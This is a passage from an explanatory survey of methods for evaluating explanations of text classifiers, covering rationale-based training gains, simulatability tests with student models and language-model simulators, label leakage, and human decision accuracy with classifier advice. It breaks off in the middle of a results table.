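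The results in the last row make it hard to judge rationales by training gain. The same marks raised the score on long reviews by 5.7 points with one loss function and lowered it by 5.3 points with another. The score also depended on which sentences had marks. Training with marks on a random 5% of the sentences gave 92.4% on the long reviews, while a well-chosen 5% gave 96.5%, slightly more than marks on all of them.

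Joshi and colleagues also tried making rationales without annotating individual sentences, by marking every word that appeared in a general sentiment dictionary. Accuracy on the long reviews reached 95.8%, against 94.8% with the dataset's own rationales. A one-point difference means little here, since the dataset's own rationales scored 94.6% on Yelp in one experiment and 93.3% in another with the same set-up. Because the dictionary did about as well, much of the gain seems to come from learning which words usually express an opinion rather than why a particular sentence is negative. However, the dictionary did worse than the dataset's own rationales on reviews that people had edited to reverse their meaning, where the individual reason matters more.

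To compare the methods at equal time, Joshi and colleagues timed 178 crowd workers, who took an average of 141 seconds to label a sentence, 110 seconds to mark the reason for a given label, and 263 seconds to do both. Starting from 1,000 labelled sentences, half an hour of marking reasons helped on unfamiliar data about as much as 24 hours of labelling. At the rates they used, half an hour yields 49 marked reasons and 24 hours yields 1,848 new labels. The benefit of marking reasons in already labelled sentences levelled off after about five hours. With larger budgets, it was better to collect new sentences with both labels and reasons than with labels alone.

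These times probably make the rationales look better than they are. Nobody needs 141 seconds to decide whether a sentence of about 20 words is positive, so much of that time must have gone on instructions or delays. Someone labelling thousands of sentences would be far faster per sentence.

### Whether random marks would do as well

A penalty on attention makes it harder for a model to memorise its training texts, whatever words the penalty favours. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BERT, are you paying attention?* by replacing each human rationale with the same number of randomly chosen words, taken from outside the rationale where possible. They say no earlier work on attention regularisation had included this control.

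They trained BERT with five versions of the penalty. The table shows three of their experiments, which used 100 film reviews, 200 sentences from the sentiment treebank, and 500 film reviews with a planted feature. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. A classifier that gives every text the same label gets about 0.33.

| Penalty | Reviews, human marks | Reviews, random | Sentences, human marks | Sentences, random | Planted, human marks | Planted, random |
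|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Absolute error | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| KL divergence | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Attention on unmarked words | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Order loss | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| None (labels only) | 0.57 | | 0.37 | | 0.55 | |

On the sentences, the model scored about 0.5 higher with human marks than with labels alone, and random marks helped just as much. The labels-only model had hardly learned the task, scoring 0.37, and almost any penalty raised its score substantially. The one exception was KL divergence. Its learning rate was thousands of times smaller than the squared error's, so its low scores probably reflect a failed search for settings. With 500 sentences, the labels-only model reached 0.85, and both kinds of marks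 added at most 0.04.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also shuffled the labels, so that a model could learn only by memorising individual texts. The labels-only model began to do this after about 100 training steps. The models with a penalty did not, and their training curves looked much the same with human and random marks. The researchers conclude that most of the improvement comes from this kind of noise. Their film review results favour human marks more than that conclusion suggests, since with 100 reviews human marks beat random ones under four of the five penalties.

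The planted feature gives the clearest evidence that the content of human rationales matters. In 75% of the training reviews, the researchers changed the sentence endings to exclamation marks if the review was positive and question marks if it was negative. BERT learned the punctuation and scored only 0.55 on ordinary reviews. Human marks raised this to about 0.8 under four penalties, and random marks matched them under only one. Even with human marks, BERT still used the cue, and under every penalty it was almost always wrong when a test review had the wrong punctuation for its label. With the absolute error as the penalty, DeBERTa, a later model, scored 0.37 on these reversed reviews when trained with human marks, compared with 0.20 with random marks and 0.05 with labels only.

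A training gain also doesn't show that the model has learned to use the human reasons. When BERT was trained on the full set of sentences with a KL divergence penalty, the agreement between its attention and the human marks rose from 0.49 to 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. But the agreement between its SHAP scores and those marks fell from 0.64 to 0.61. Either the penalty changed the attention weights but had little effect on what the classifier relied on, or SHAP could not detect the change.

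### When rationales change the explanations but not the accuracy

Training on rationales can also change a model's explanations without changing its accuracy. Resck and colleagues trained classifiers both to predict the label from the full text and to give the correct class a higher score for the human rationale alone than for random words from the same text. They varied the weight on each goal and looked for models that no other model beat on both accuracy and plausibility. They measured plausibility as the agreement between LIME's explanations and the human rationales.

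They tried three types of model on three datasets. In all nine combinations, the model they selected was more plausible than the one trained on labels alone, by 0.4 to 7.0 points. Accuracy rose by at most 0.6 points in five combinations and fell by less than a point in three. In the ninth, a simple word-frequency model for hate speech, plausibility rose by 7.0 points and accuracy fell by 9.4.

Resck and colleagues picked these nine models by hand from plots of the test results, so the small accuracy gains may be due to chance. In most cases they also trained only the final layer, which leaves the model's representation of the words unchanged and limits how much rationales could help. Judged only by training gain, these rationales would still seem worthless, or harmful for the hate speech model, but anyone who wants classifiers with readable explanations could reasonably value them.

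### Adding written reasons to the input

In *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?*, Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues (2025) compared explanations written by people with those written by four language models. They used 840 sentence pairs from E-SNLI and 750 health claims paired with medical evidence, and appended each explanation to the text. They then trained four smaller BERT-type models on the combined texts, and had three large language models classify such texts without training on the task.

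The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with no reasons. The figures for human reasons follow from the differences the paper reports.

| Source of the reasons | Trained models, E-SNLI | Trained models, health | Untrained models, E-SNLI | Untrained models, health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +29.0 | +2.7 | +15.5 | −9.0 |
| Best language model | +19.4 | +7.0 | −7.1 | +5.2 |
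| Worst language model | +8.3 | +3.7 | −15.5 | −7.6 |

The trained models benefited from reasons from every source, and on the health claims they benefited more from machine-written reasons than from human ones. The untrained models mostly did worse with machine-written reasons. Dhaini and colleagues suggest that these models had not learned to use the reasons, which may have clashed with the models' own reasoning. All the language models involved date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may respond differently.

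The test texts also came with reasons, so these figures don't measure the effect of training alone. Part of the benefit may be label leakage. *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility* (Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier finding that a classifier can get 96.83% of E-SNLI labels right from the human explanation alone. Dhaini and colleagues told their language models not to reveal or hint at the label, but the E-SNLI annotators had written their reasons years earlier for a different purpose. The human reasons may therefore have done better on E-SNLI because they give away the answer more openly. Leakage can't explain everything, because the human reasons for the health claims made the untrained models worse.

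Kunz and colleagues tested how BERT performs on E-SNLI when human reasons are missing at test time. BERT got 89.8% right with no reasons and 99.3% with human reasons in both training and testing. When it was trained on human reasons but tested with ones generated by GPT-2, it got 84.4%. Training on generated reasons as well raised this to 86.6%, still below the model with no reasons. A deployed classifier could not reach 99.3%, because nobody has a human explanation for a text that hasn't been labeled yet.

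None of these datasets involves labelling a single text. In E-SNLI, the label depends on a step of reasoning between two sentences, which a written explanation can spell out. The health explanations add knowledge by summarising the findings of medical studies. An explanation of a film review's label would usually just repeat an opinion the review already states, so it would probably help less. Explanations might help more for classes such as authorship, where they could report a count that the model would otherwise have to learn.

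### Testing the features inside a language model

The same approach has spread to explanations of how language models work internally. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while reading a text, using only a few features at a time from a long list. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to something a person can name, such as a topic or a tone.

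Nobody has a list of the true features to compare a sparse autoencoder's features with, so they have to be judged by usefulness instead of correctness. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tests them by sparse probing, which means training a simple classifier on a few of them. The obvious baseline is a classifier trained directly on the activations, and it is hard to beat. A human rationale can give a model information that its training texts don't contain, but an autoencoder computes its features from the activations and can't add information to them. It can only make the existing information easier to learn, which should matter most when labels are few or noisy.

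A failure to improve classification is weak evidence that the features are wrong, because the direct classifier may already have found everything useful. Many tasks also leave little room for improvement. On one dataset in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, every score is at least 0.991, so even a correct set of features could hardly stand out. On another, scores range from 0.551 to 0.856, so comparing methods is more informative.

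### Controls for a training gain

Each of the other sources of a gain calls for a different control.

| What else could produce or hide the gain | Control |
|---|---|
| Any penalty slows down memorising | Train with the same number of random words |
| The labels-only model failed to learn | Use several runs and check that it beats a constant answer |
| The baseline is near its ceiling, or data are plentiful | Repeat with different amounts of data and on unfamiliar datasets |
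| One loss function suits the rationales | Try several losses with the same rationales |
| The reason gives away the label | Classify from the reason alone, and withhold reasons at test time |
| The annotators spent extra time | Spend the same time on more labels |

Dhaini and colleagues gave models reasons chosen at random from the dataset, which are the equivalent of random words for written explanations. The models did worse with these than with the real reasons, so the content of the reasons made a difference.

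The controls in the table don't help if the purpose is to explain a particular classifier. A passage about God might help a new model far more than "Posting" would, even if the newsgroup classifier had relied on "Posting" and ignored the passage. The passage would then score higher on training gain despite being the unfaithful explanation, because the new model is trained to predict the true label. Pruthi and colleagues (2022) instead trained a student model to reproduce the classifier's outputs.

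## Judging explanations by whether they help predict the classifier

An explanation of a classifier should help readers predict what the classifier will do, including its mistakes. Someone who knows that the newsgroup classifier relies on "Posting" can predict that it will label a Christian's post "atheism" if the header contains that word. Simulation accuracy counts this prediction as correct because it matches the classifier's output, whereas a measure based on true labels would count it as an error.

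Researchers can measure this without gold rationales by comparing the reader's guesses with the classifier's outputs, even for classes that no annotator can explain. The measure could also help them choose between attribution methods, which often disagree. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) compared the 10% of words that each of seven methods rated most important in film reviews. LIME's selections overlapped with those of the other six by only 11% to 16%, while two random selections would overlap by 10%.

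### A student that imitates the classifier

Pruthi and colleagues compare the classifier to a university admissions committee. An applicant can study past applications and decisions to work out whom the committee admits. If the committee had also explained those decisions, and the explanations were informative, the applicant should be better at predicting new ones. In the test based on this idea, the classifier is the "teacher" and the applicant is a "student" model:

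1. Run the teacher on a set of texts and record its outputs.
2. Train one student on the texts and outputs.
3. Train a second student on the same texts and outputs, plus an explanation of each output.
4. Give both students new texts without explanations, and count how often each one matches the teacher.

The simulation accuracy of a student S for a teacher T is their expected agreement:

A(S, T) = E[1{S(x) = T(x)}]

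The term in the brackets is 1 if the student and teacher give text x the same label and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over test texts, so the calculation doesn't use the true labels. The value of the explanations is the second student's A minus the first student's. If the first student matches the teacher on 920 of 1,000 reviews and the second on 940, their value is 2 percentage points.

A complete list of the teacher's weights would let a student imitate it perfectly, but a person could learn nothing from the list. Pruthi and colleagues therefore accept only explanations that people can read, such as marked words. They also use students built differently from the teacher, so that the students can't copy its weights.

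The students learn from the marks by attention regularisation or by multitask learning, in which the student predicts both the label and the marked words in the hope that learning one task helps with the other. Pruthi and colleagues first tried both methods with people as the teachers, using the film reviews that Zaidan and colleagues annotated in 2007. The table shows the accuracy of a BERT student in percent.

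| Training | 600 reviews | 900 reviews | 1,200 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 75.5 | 79.0 | 81.1 |
| Human rationales, multitask learning | 75.2 | 80.0 | 82.5 |
| Human rationales, attention regularisation | 81.5 | 83.1 | 84.0 |

With 600 reviews, attention regularisation added 6 points, while multitask learning made the student slightly worse. The benefit depends on how the model learns from the rationales, as Joshi and colleagues found with their loss functions. Because the teachers were people, the students were also learning the true labels. These figures are therefore training gains and don't measure how well anyone can predict a classifier.

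Pruthi and colleagues tested whether better explanations produce better students by deleting human marks at random. As they raised the probability of deletion from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, the student's accuracy fell (a correlation of −0.72). The remaining marks were still correct, so the test doesn't show whether wrong marks also lower accuracy.

### Which attribution methods help the student

In the main experiment, the teacher was a BERT classifier that labelled 93.5% of film reviews correctly. Each attribution method marked 10% of the words in a review. Pruthi and colleagues also tried no marks, random marks and deliberately "trivial" marks. The trivial marks covered the first 10% of the words if the teacher's label was positive and the next 10% if it was negative. The table gives the simulation accuracy of three of the students. The first two learned by attention regularisation and the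 third by multitask learning.

| Explanation | BERT, 2,000 reviews | LSTM with attention, 2,000 reviews | LSTM without attention, 4,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6 | 82.1 | 71.1 |
| Random words | 92.4 | 82.2 | 75.8 |
| Trivial | 88.3 | 72.4 | 77.4 |
| LIME | 92.6 | 83.7 | 77.1 |
| Gradient norm | 92.4 | 83.9 | 77.3 |
| Gradient × input | 92.2 | 83.8 | 77.0 |
| DeepLIFT | 93.4 | 83.5 | 74.8 |
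| Layer conductance | 93.5 | 85.5 | 79.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 93.6 | 85.5 | 78.8 |
| Attention | 95.2 | 84.6 | 78.1 |

Layer conductance scores the units in one layer of the network, here the first, and combines these into a score for each word. It did well, as did integrated gradients and the teacher's attention weights. Pruthi and colleagues rate attention and integrated gradients as the most effective overall, and LIME and the simple gradient methods as the least. Attention marks also helped the LSTM that has no attention, so their benefit is not limited to students that learn by adjusting their own attention, where they might seem to have an unfair advantage.

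The trivial marks made the first two students much worse, probably because they directed the students to the start of the review regardless of its content. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that such explanations can't beat no explanation. The LSTM without attention is an exception, scoring 77.4% with trivial marks and 71.1% with no marks, though the difference is not statistically significant. Random marks also raised its score, to 75.8%, so much of its improvement may come from having a second task to learn, regardless of what is marked. This student scored 7.0 points higher with attention marks than with no marks, but only 2.3 points higher than with random marks.

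The teacher is about 93.5% accurate, so a student that gave every review its true label would match the teacher about 93.5% of the time. A student can score higher only by reproducing some of the teacher's errors. The BERT student with attention marks, at 95.2%, must have reproduced at least a quarter of them (1.7 of the 6.5 percentage points). Students that scored below 93.5%, including every LSTM in the table, may just have become better at recognising a favourable review.

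The ranking of the methods also depends on the student. Pruthi and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. τ averaged 0.95 between LSTM students with different training settings, but 0.52 across different kinds of student and ways of learning.

Agreement with the removal metrics, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, was lower still, at 0.39. LIME ranked first on both but did not help the BERT student. Pruthi and colleagues suggest that the removal metrics favour LIME because it learns from texts with words deleted, and the metrics test the classifier on similar texts.

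### People as the students

People predicted the teacher's labels no better after seeing attribution marks than after seeing random ones. Pruthi and colleagues showed 30 crowd workers 40 reviews with the teacher's labels and marked words, then asked them to predict its labels for 20 more reviews without marks. The teacher had mislabelled half of the reviews, so a worker who gave every review its correct label would score about 50%. Workers who had seen random marks averaged 75%, compared with 69% for attention and 68% for LIME.

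None of these differences was statistically significant, and with so few workers, only a very large difference could have been. Hase and Bansal (2020) had earlier trained people on 16 or 32 examples and also found no significant differences between methods. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that a few fixed examples are not enough for people to learn how a classifier behaves, and suggest letting people query it with their own texts.

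All three groups scored well above 50%, including the one whose marks contained no information, so the workers must have predicted many of the teacher's errors without a useful explanation. They may have learned something from the 40 labels, or misjudged the same reviews as the teacher, since a review with mixed opinions can mislead both. A reader can make the same mistakes as a classifier without understanding them, so high simulation accuracy means little without a comparison group that saw no explanations, which this experiment lacked.

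### Explanations that give away the label

Label leakage occurs when an explanation reveals the label but not the reason for it. Suppose a classifier's explanations always highlight the first word of a text when the label is "positive" and the second word when it is "negative". For the review "I had great expectations, but this was not a great movie", the highlighted word would be "had", and anyone who had worked out the pattern would know that the label was "negative". They could predict the classifier perfectly from its explanations without learning why it chose any label.

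The student test prevents this by withholding explanations when it measures simulation accuracy. The trivial marks in the film review experiment follow almost the same code, and they would have received a perfect score if the students had seen them at test time.

Sincere explanations leak the answer too, and not only in E-SNLI. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) estimate that about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E, the set of commonsense questions, are enough on their own for a model to predict the answer. They don't consider this a fault, since a good reason for an answer usually points to that answer. They therefore let the reader see the explanation at test time and adjust the score for leakage afterwards.

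Their reader, or simulator, is a language model called T5, which they trained to predict another model's outputs. For each item, they check whether it succeeds when it sees the input and the explanation, the input alone, and the explanation alone. The gain for one item is:

gain = 1{right with input and explanation} − 1{right with input alone}

This is 1 if the explanation corrected the simulator, −1 if it misled it, and 0 if it made no difference. An explanation counts as leaking if the simulator succeeds with the explanation alone. The leakage-adjusted score gives the two groups equal weight, however many items each contains:

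LAS = ½ × (mean gain for leaking explanations + mean gain for non-leaking explanations)

Suppose that 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise the number of correct predictions by 18, a mean gain of 0.20. The other ten lower the number by one, a mean gain of −0.10. The unadjusted gain is 17 points, but the adjusted score is 5.

The adjustment can reverse a comparison. One model in the study chose answers to commonsense questions and then explained them. The simulator predicted the model's answers correctly 92.3% of the time, compared with 90.1% for human answers and explanations. After the adjustment, the model's explanations scored −1.3 and the human explanations scored 14.7.

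Hase and colleagues tested the automatic simulator by doing its task themselves for 600 items. Their judgments of which explanations leaked correlated fairly well with the simulator's (0.53), but the gains for individual items correlated only weakly (0.29). The simulator also missed a lot of leakage, since the researchers could guess the answer from 87 of the 214 explanations it classed as non-leaking. These errors matter because the non-leaking group is usually small but makes up half of the score.

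Crowd workers who rated explanations from 1 to 5 tended to prefer those that leaked the answer. Their ratings were predicted better by the simulator's success at guessing the answer from the explanation alone than by its success with the input and explanation together. The adjusted gain didn't predict the ratings well. A plausibility rating may therefore partly reflect how openly an explanation states the answer.

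Pruthi and colleagues object that averaging the two groups doesn't remove the benefit of leaking. If every explanation leaks, the non-leaking group is empty and the score is undefined. If all but one leak, a meaningless code can still score well. For example, if the simulator is right on 70% of the inputs without explanations and the code raises this to 100%, the leaking group gains 30 points. Even if the remaining explanation makes no difference, averaging 30 and 0 gives an adjusted score of 15, about the same as the score for human explanations on the commonsense questions.

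The adjustment therefore only reduces the reward for leaking. Withholding explanations at test time eliminates it, but then the test measures only what the reader can apply to other texts. If a classifier mislabels one review because of an unusual name, an accurate explanation of that error might teach a student nothing it could use on other reviews.

### Language models as readers

Researchers can give a language model the explanations in a prompt instead of training a student for each method. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to compare explanations of text classifiers this way. It tested 24,560 combinations of dataset, classifier and method for about $7, far less than a study with people would cost.

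*ConSim* explains a classifier in terms of concepts, which are directions in the classifier's internal activations. It presents each concept as a list of the words that activate it most. For example, a classifier that assigns occupations to biographies might have a concept with the words "dentistry" and "teeth". The explanation reports how strongly each concept counts for or against each occupation.

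In each test, the simulator first receives a description of the task and, in some versions, the concepts that matter for each class. It then sees 20 texts with the classifier's outputs, sometimes with the concepts behind each output. Finally, without explanations, it predicts the classifier's outputs for 20 new texts. The texts come from datasets on occupations and on emotions in tweets, and from two collections of film reviews.

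Non-negative matrix factorisation, which builds concepts only from positive parts, gave the most useful explanations, ahead of sparse autoencoders. Two other methods of finding concepts ranked below giving no explanation. Google's Gemini 1.5 models produced similar rankings when they replaced GPT-4o-mini, but Poché and colleagues caution that nobody has shown that people would produce the same ranking.

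These rankings depend heavily on tests in which the researchers hid the class names, so that "surgeon" became "Class_0". Explanations clearly helped in those tests but made no detectable difference when the real names were shown. GPT-4o-mini can recognise a surgeon's biography without help, and with the real names it seems to have classified the texts itself and ignored the prompt's information about the classifier.

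### Solving the task instead of predicting the classifier

Some of the same researchers later examined this shortcut more closely in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026). They repeated the test with newer simulators, more datasets and two further types of explanation, LIME's word scores and free-text rationales. They chose texts so that the classifier misclassified half of them, which means a simulator that always gave the true label would score 0.5.

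On several datasets, simulators scored above 0.7 when they had only the class names and a description of the task, with no explanations or classifier outputs. A score of 0.7 means that they gave the same wrong answer as the classifier on at least 40% of its errors ((0.7 − 0.5) / 0.5). For instance, a biography of a medical researcher might lead both the simulator and the classifier to answer "professor" instead of "physician".

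Explanations did little to help the simulators predict the classifier. For three of the four simulators, the gains were small compared with the variation between experiments, and for Llama-3.1-8B the explanations did not help in the same way. The content of the explanation also seemed to matter less than it should. One method described the classifier's "dentist" class with the words "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth, board-certified", while another gave "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as a concept that counted against that class. Yet the average score across the three versions of the prompt was 0.712 with either method.

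Telling the simulator to imitate a classifier, even where it disagreed, generally lowered its score. Explanations helped most clearly with groups of emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger, annoyance and neutral. The simulator's own judgment was less useful there, so explanations could help more. Poché and colleagues consider these results consistent with a shortcut, but they do not claim that the simulators ignored the explanations.

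Hiding the class names creates a different problem, because the simulator then has to work out what Class_0 means, and an explanation can help by revealing that it means "surgeon". To test this, the researchers wrote explanations containing only the class name. They beat every genuine concept method, even though they convey nothing about how the classifier decides. The words "dentistry" and "teeth" presumably help partly for the same reason, so much of the gain in the original *ConSim* experiments may come from leakage.

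All of these simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and answered without step-by-step reasoning. A stronger model might be better at following an instruction to imitate a classifier. But it would also be better at the task itself, which could make it more likely to use the shortcut on easy datasets.

### Predicting the answer to another question

In counterfactual simulation, the reader sees an explanation of one output and predicts another, which prevents simple leakage. For example, a reader might be told that a classifier labelled "I had great expectations, but this was not a great movie" as negative because of the words "not a great movie". The reader then predicts its label for "I had great expectations, and this was a great movie". The label should change if the explanation is right, but it may not if the classifier actually relied on "expectations".

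*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) was an early use of this test on language models' explanations of their own answers. According to *ConSim*'s successor, it found that the explanations often fail to match what the models do when the input changes. More recently, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne and colleagues, 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion, stated in its subtitle, that such explanations help predict model behavior.

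Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared several kinds of explanation on 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about the same Wikipedia passage. The models they explained, versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen with 7 or 8 billion parameters, either answer from the passage or reply that it contains no answer. The test has two phases:

1. A judge, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, sees the first question, the model's answer to it and the second question, and predicts the model's answer to the second.
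2. The judge predicts again after also seeing an explanation of the first answer.

The gain is the rise in the share of predictions that exactly match the model's real answer. Hong and Roth also ran a version of the student test, training a smaller model to imitate the answers with or without also training it on the explanations. The table gives the gains in percentage points for two of the models.

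| Explanation | Judge, Llama | Judge, Mistral | Student, Llama | Student, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's reasoning before it answers | +24.0 | +18.4 | +15.3 | +3.3 |
| Most important sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Most important sentence and word | +8.9 | +8.1 | −1.0 | +0.1 |
| Model's reason, written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +0.5 | +4.3 |
| Important features, put into fluent prose | +1.7 | +2.2 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
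| Most important word | −0.3 | −1.1 | −0.8 | 0.0 |

An attribution method selected the important sentences and words. A whole sentence improved the judge's predictions much more than a single word did. A fluent rewrite of the same evidence removed most of the benefit. The selection mattered too, since a randomly chosen sentence improved predictions for Llama by only 4.5 points.

The judge and student results differ most for the important sentence, which improved the judge's result by 16.9 points for Llama but didn't improve the student's. Hong and Roth attribute such differences to the judge testing whether an explanation helps with an immediate prediction, and the student testing whether a model can learn from it. A simpler reason may be that the judge's prompts, as the paper prints them, contain the questions but not the passage, whereas the student's input includes the passage. A quoted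 sentence may therefore help the judge by supplying part of the passage, which the student already has.

One of their examples fits this account. The second question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the judge first guessed 1890. The judge then read in the model's reasoning that the passage refers only to an Office of *Western* Medicine, and changed its prediction to "no answer", which was correct. It had learned a fact about the passage, and any competent model would have given the same answer.

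The size of the gains also depends on the judge. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini, the gain from Llama's reasoning was still large, at 17.9 points, but the gain from the important sentence fell from 16.9 to 3.9.

### Swapping the explanations between models

If an explanation conveys how a particular model behaves, it should be less useful for predicting a different one. Hong and Roth tested this by giving the judge one model's reasoning and asking it to predict another model's answers. Llama's reasoning improved the judge's predictions of Llama by 24.0 points and its predictions of the other two models by an average of 18.2. They conclude that most of the benefit comes from information about the task, and a smaller part from information about the model.

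Even the smaller part is probably an overestimate, because some models are easier to predict than others. By the same comparison, Mistral's reasoning seems more useful for predicting the other models (20.4 points on average) than for predicting Mistral itself (18.4). A fairer comparison keeps the predicted model the same and changes only which model's reasoning the judge reads. The averages below are calculated from Hong and Roth's results.

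| Model to predict | Gain from its own reasoning | Average gain from the other two models' reasoning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 24.0 | 20.9 | 3.1 |
| Mistral | 18.4 | 16.9 | 1.5 |
| Qwen | 22.3 | 21.0 | 1.3 |

On this comparison, other models' reasoning provides 87% to 94% of the benefit. The student's 15.3-point gain from Llama's reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. Hong and Roth argue that leaked answers alone can't easily explain the gain, since the student sees no explanation at test time. But a student that learns to reason well about passages will give more correct answers, and so match Llama more often wherever Llama is right.

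The sizes of these gains won't carry over to text classification, because a reader can usually see the whole text and can often guess the classifier's choice from a short list of labels. The swap is easy to adapt, though. Researchers could train two classifiers on the same labels, exchange their explanations, and see whether simulation accuracy falls. If it doesn't, the explanations describe the task rather than the individual classifiers.

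### Making the test depend on the classifier

The choice of test texts can also separate the two kinds of knowledge. Poché and colleagues recommend including more of the classifier's errors, using tasks that the simulator can't easily solve, and adding a baseline explanation that only names the class. Including more errors makes the true label a less useful guess at the classifier's output, but this only partly solves the problem because a simulator can make the same errors on its own.

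A stricter test would use two classifiers for the same task and only the texts on which they disagree. With two classes, a reader who ignores the explanations and makes the same guess for both classifiers will match exactly one of them on each text, and so will average 50% however well they know the task. The newsgroup classifiers trained with and without message headers would make a good pair, because an explanation that mentions "Posting" should help a reader predict the first but not the second.

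Classes that people can't tell apart are well suited to simulation tests, because readers can't rely much on their own knowledge of the task. A reader who can't distinguish Hamilton from Madison would predict a classifier much better after learning that it counts "upon". A language model might be a poor choice of reader, since it has probably been trained on the Federalist Papers and on information about who wrote them. Unpublished texts by less famous authors would be safer.

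## Judging explanations by whether people decide better

Human decision accuracy measures how often people's labels match the true ones. A content moderator, for example, has to decide whether each post is hate speech, even if they can predict the classifier's output perfectly. The case for this measure is that people read explanations to make decisions or catch a classifier's errors. An explanation that helps with neither is hard to call good, however closely it matches a gold rationale. The measure also requires only true labels, which exist for many classes that no annotator can explain.

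### Spotting fake hotel reviews

Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, a task people do badly. Their data contained 800 genuine TripAdvisor reviews of Chicago hotels and 800 fake ones written by crowd workers. A classifier that adds up word weights labelled 87% of held-out reviews correctly. In each condition, 80 new crowd workers saw three training examples and then labelled 20 reviews each, with a bonus for every correct answer.

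Workers who saw only the reviews were right 51.1% of the time, about the same as guessing. Three other groups saw an explanation but not the classifier's label. The first saw the ten words with the largest weights highlighted in a single colour. The second saw a heatmap, with darker shades for larger weights, and the third saw two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake. The highlights didn't show whether a word counted towards "genuine" or "fake", because that could have given away the label. Both kinds of highlighting improved accuracy slightly, while the similar reviews made no statistically significant difference.

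Even the small gain from highlighting may have depended on the training examples. One was a fake review with "my" highlighted many times, and a participant reported looking for other reviews with a lot of "my" and "I".

Showing the label made a much larger difference.

| What people saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Label | 61.9% |
| Label and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
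| Label and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Label and a statement that the classifier is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| (Classifier alone) | 87.0% |

Adding the heatmap seems to raise people's accuracy by more than 10 points over showing the label alone. However, people can gain accuracy either by checking the label or simply by trusting it more.

### Following the label or checking it

When people see the classifier's label, their accuracy depends on three quantities:

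decision accuracy = *m* × *a* + (1 − *m*) × *r*

The classifier gets a share *m* of the labels right. People accept a share *a* of the correct labels and correct a share *r* of the wrong ones. When Lai and Tan's workers saw a heatmap, they accepted 78.7% of the labels and were accurate 72.5% of the time, which implies that *a* was about 0.79 and *r* about 0.26. In 1,000 reviews, they would have corrected about 34 of the classifier's 130 errors and rejected about 179 of its 870 correct labels.

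They accepted 79% of the correct labels and 74% of the wrong ones, so they could barely tell the two apart. Someone who accepted 78.7% of the labels at random would have been right 71.2% of the time (0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13), almost as often as they were. The heatmap therefore seems to help almost entirely by making people accept the label more often.

Uninformative additions also persuaded workers. They accepted 73.4% of the labels when the heatmap highlighted random words, significantly more than with the label alone. Telling workers that the classifier was only 50% accurate, which would make its advice worthless, also improved their accuracy. That effect disappeared when Lai and Tan added that 50% meant "correct 5 out of 10 times". When a classifier is far better than its users, anything that makes them follow its advice will improve their decisions, so a gain in accuracy is weak evidence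 that the explanation is good.

Accepting a wrong label is usually called overreliance, but the person hasn't always made a mistake. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that people should rely on whichever party is more likely to be right, and that doing so is still appropriate when that party turns out to be wrong in a particular case. Lai and Tan's workers would have done best by copying every label, with 87% accuracy. Lai and Tan want people to keep the final decision for ethical and legal reasons, but a person who can't recognise the classifier's errors adds little to its decisions.

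Unaided people scored almost 36 percentage points below the classifier on this task, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. But people who don't know how to spot fake reviews also can't check the explanation. A reader who sees "my" highlighted can confirm that the word is in the review, but not that fake reviews use it more often. Some errors can't be detected from the text at all because, as Lai and Tan point out, anyone can copy a genuine review word for word and post it as their own.

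### Three tasks for the same explanations

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, removed the reward for following the classifier. In each of their tasks, the classifier had mislabelled half of the texts. They used Amazon product reviews, labelled positive or negative, and abstracts of scientific papers in computer science, mathematics or physics. The tasks were:

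1. **Choosing the better model.** People saw the evidence that a good classifier and a worse one had each used for the same label, and chose the more reasonable classifier.
2. **Recovering the classifier's label.** People saw only the three most important words or phrases and guessed the class. A guess counted as correct if it matched the classifier's label, even when that label was wrong.
3. **Correcting uncertain predictions.** People saw the label, its low probability, and the top three pieces of evidence for and against it. They guessed the true class without seeing the text.

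A confident answer scored 1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong, and an unconfident one scored 0.5 or −0.5. In the first two tasks, people could also state no preference, which scored 0. The table gives the average scores for seven of the nine methods.

| Method | Better model: reviews | Better model: abstracts | Classifier's label: reviews | Classifier's label: abstracts | True label: reviews | True label: abstracts |
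|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.02 | −0.11 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
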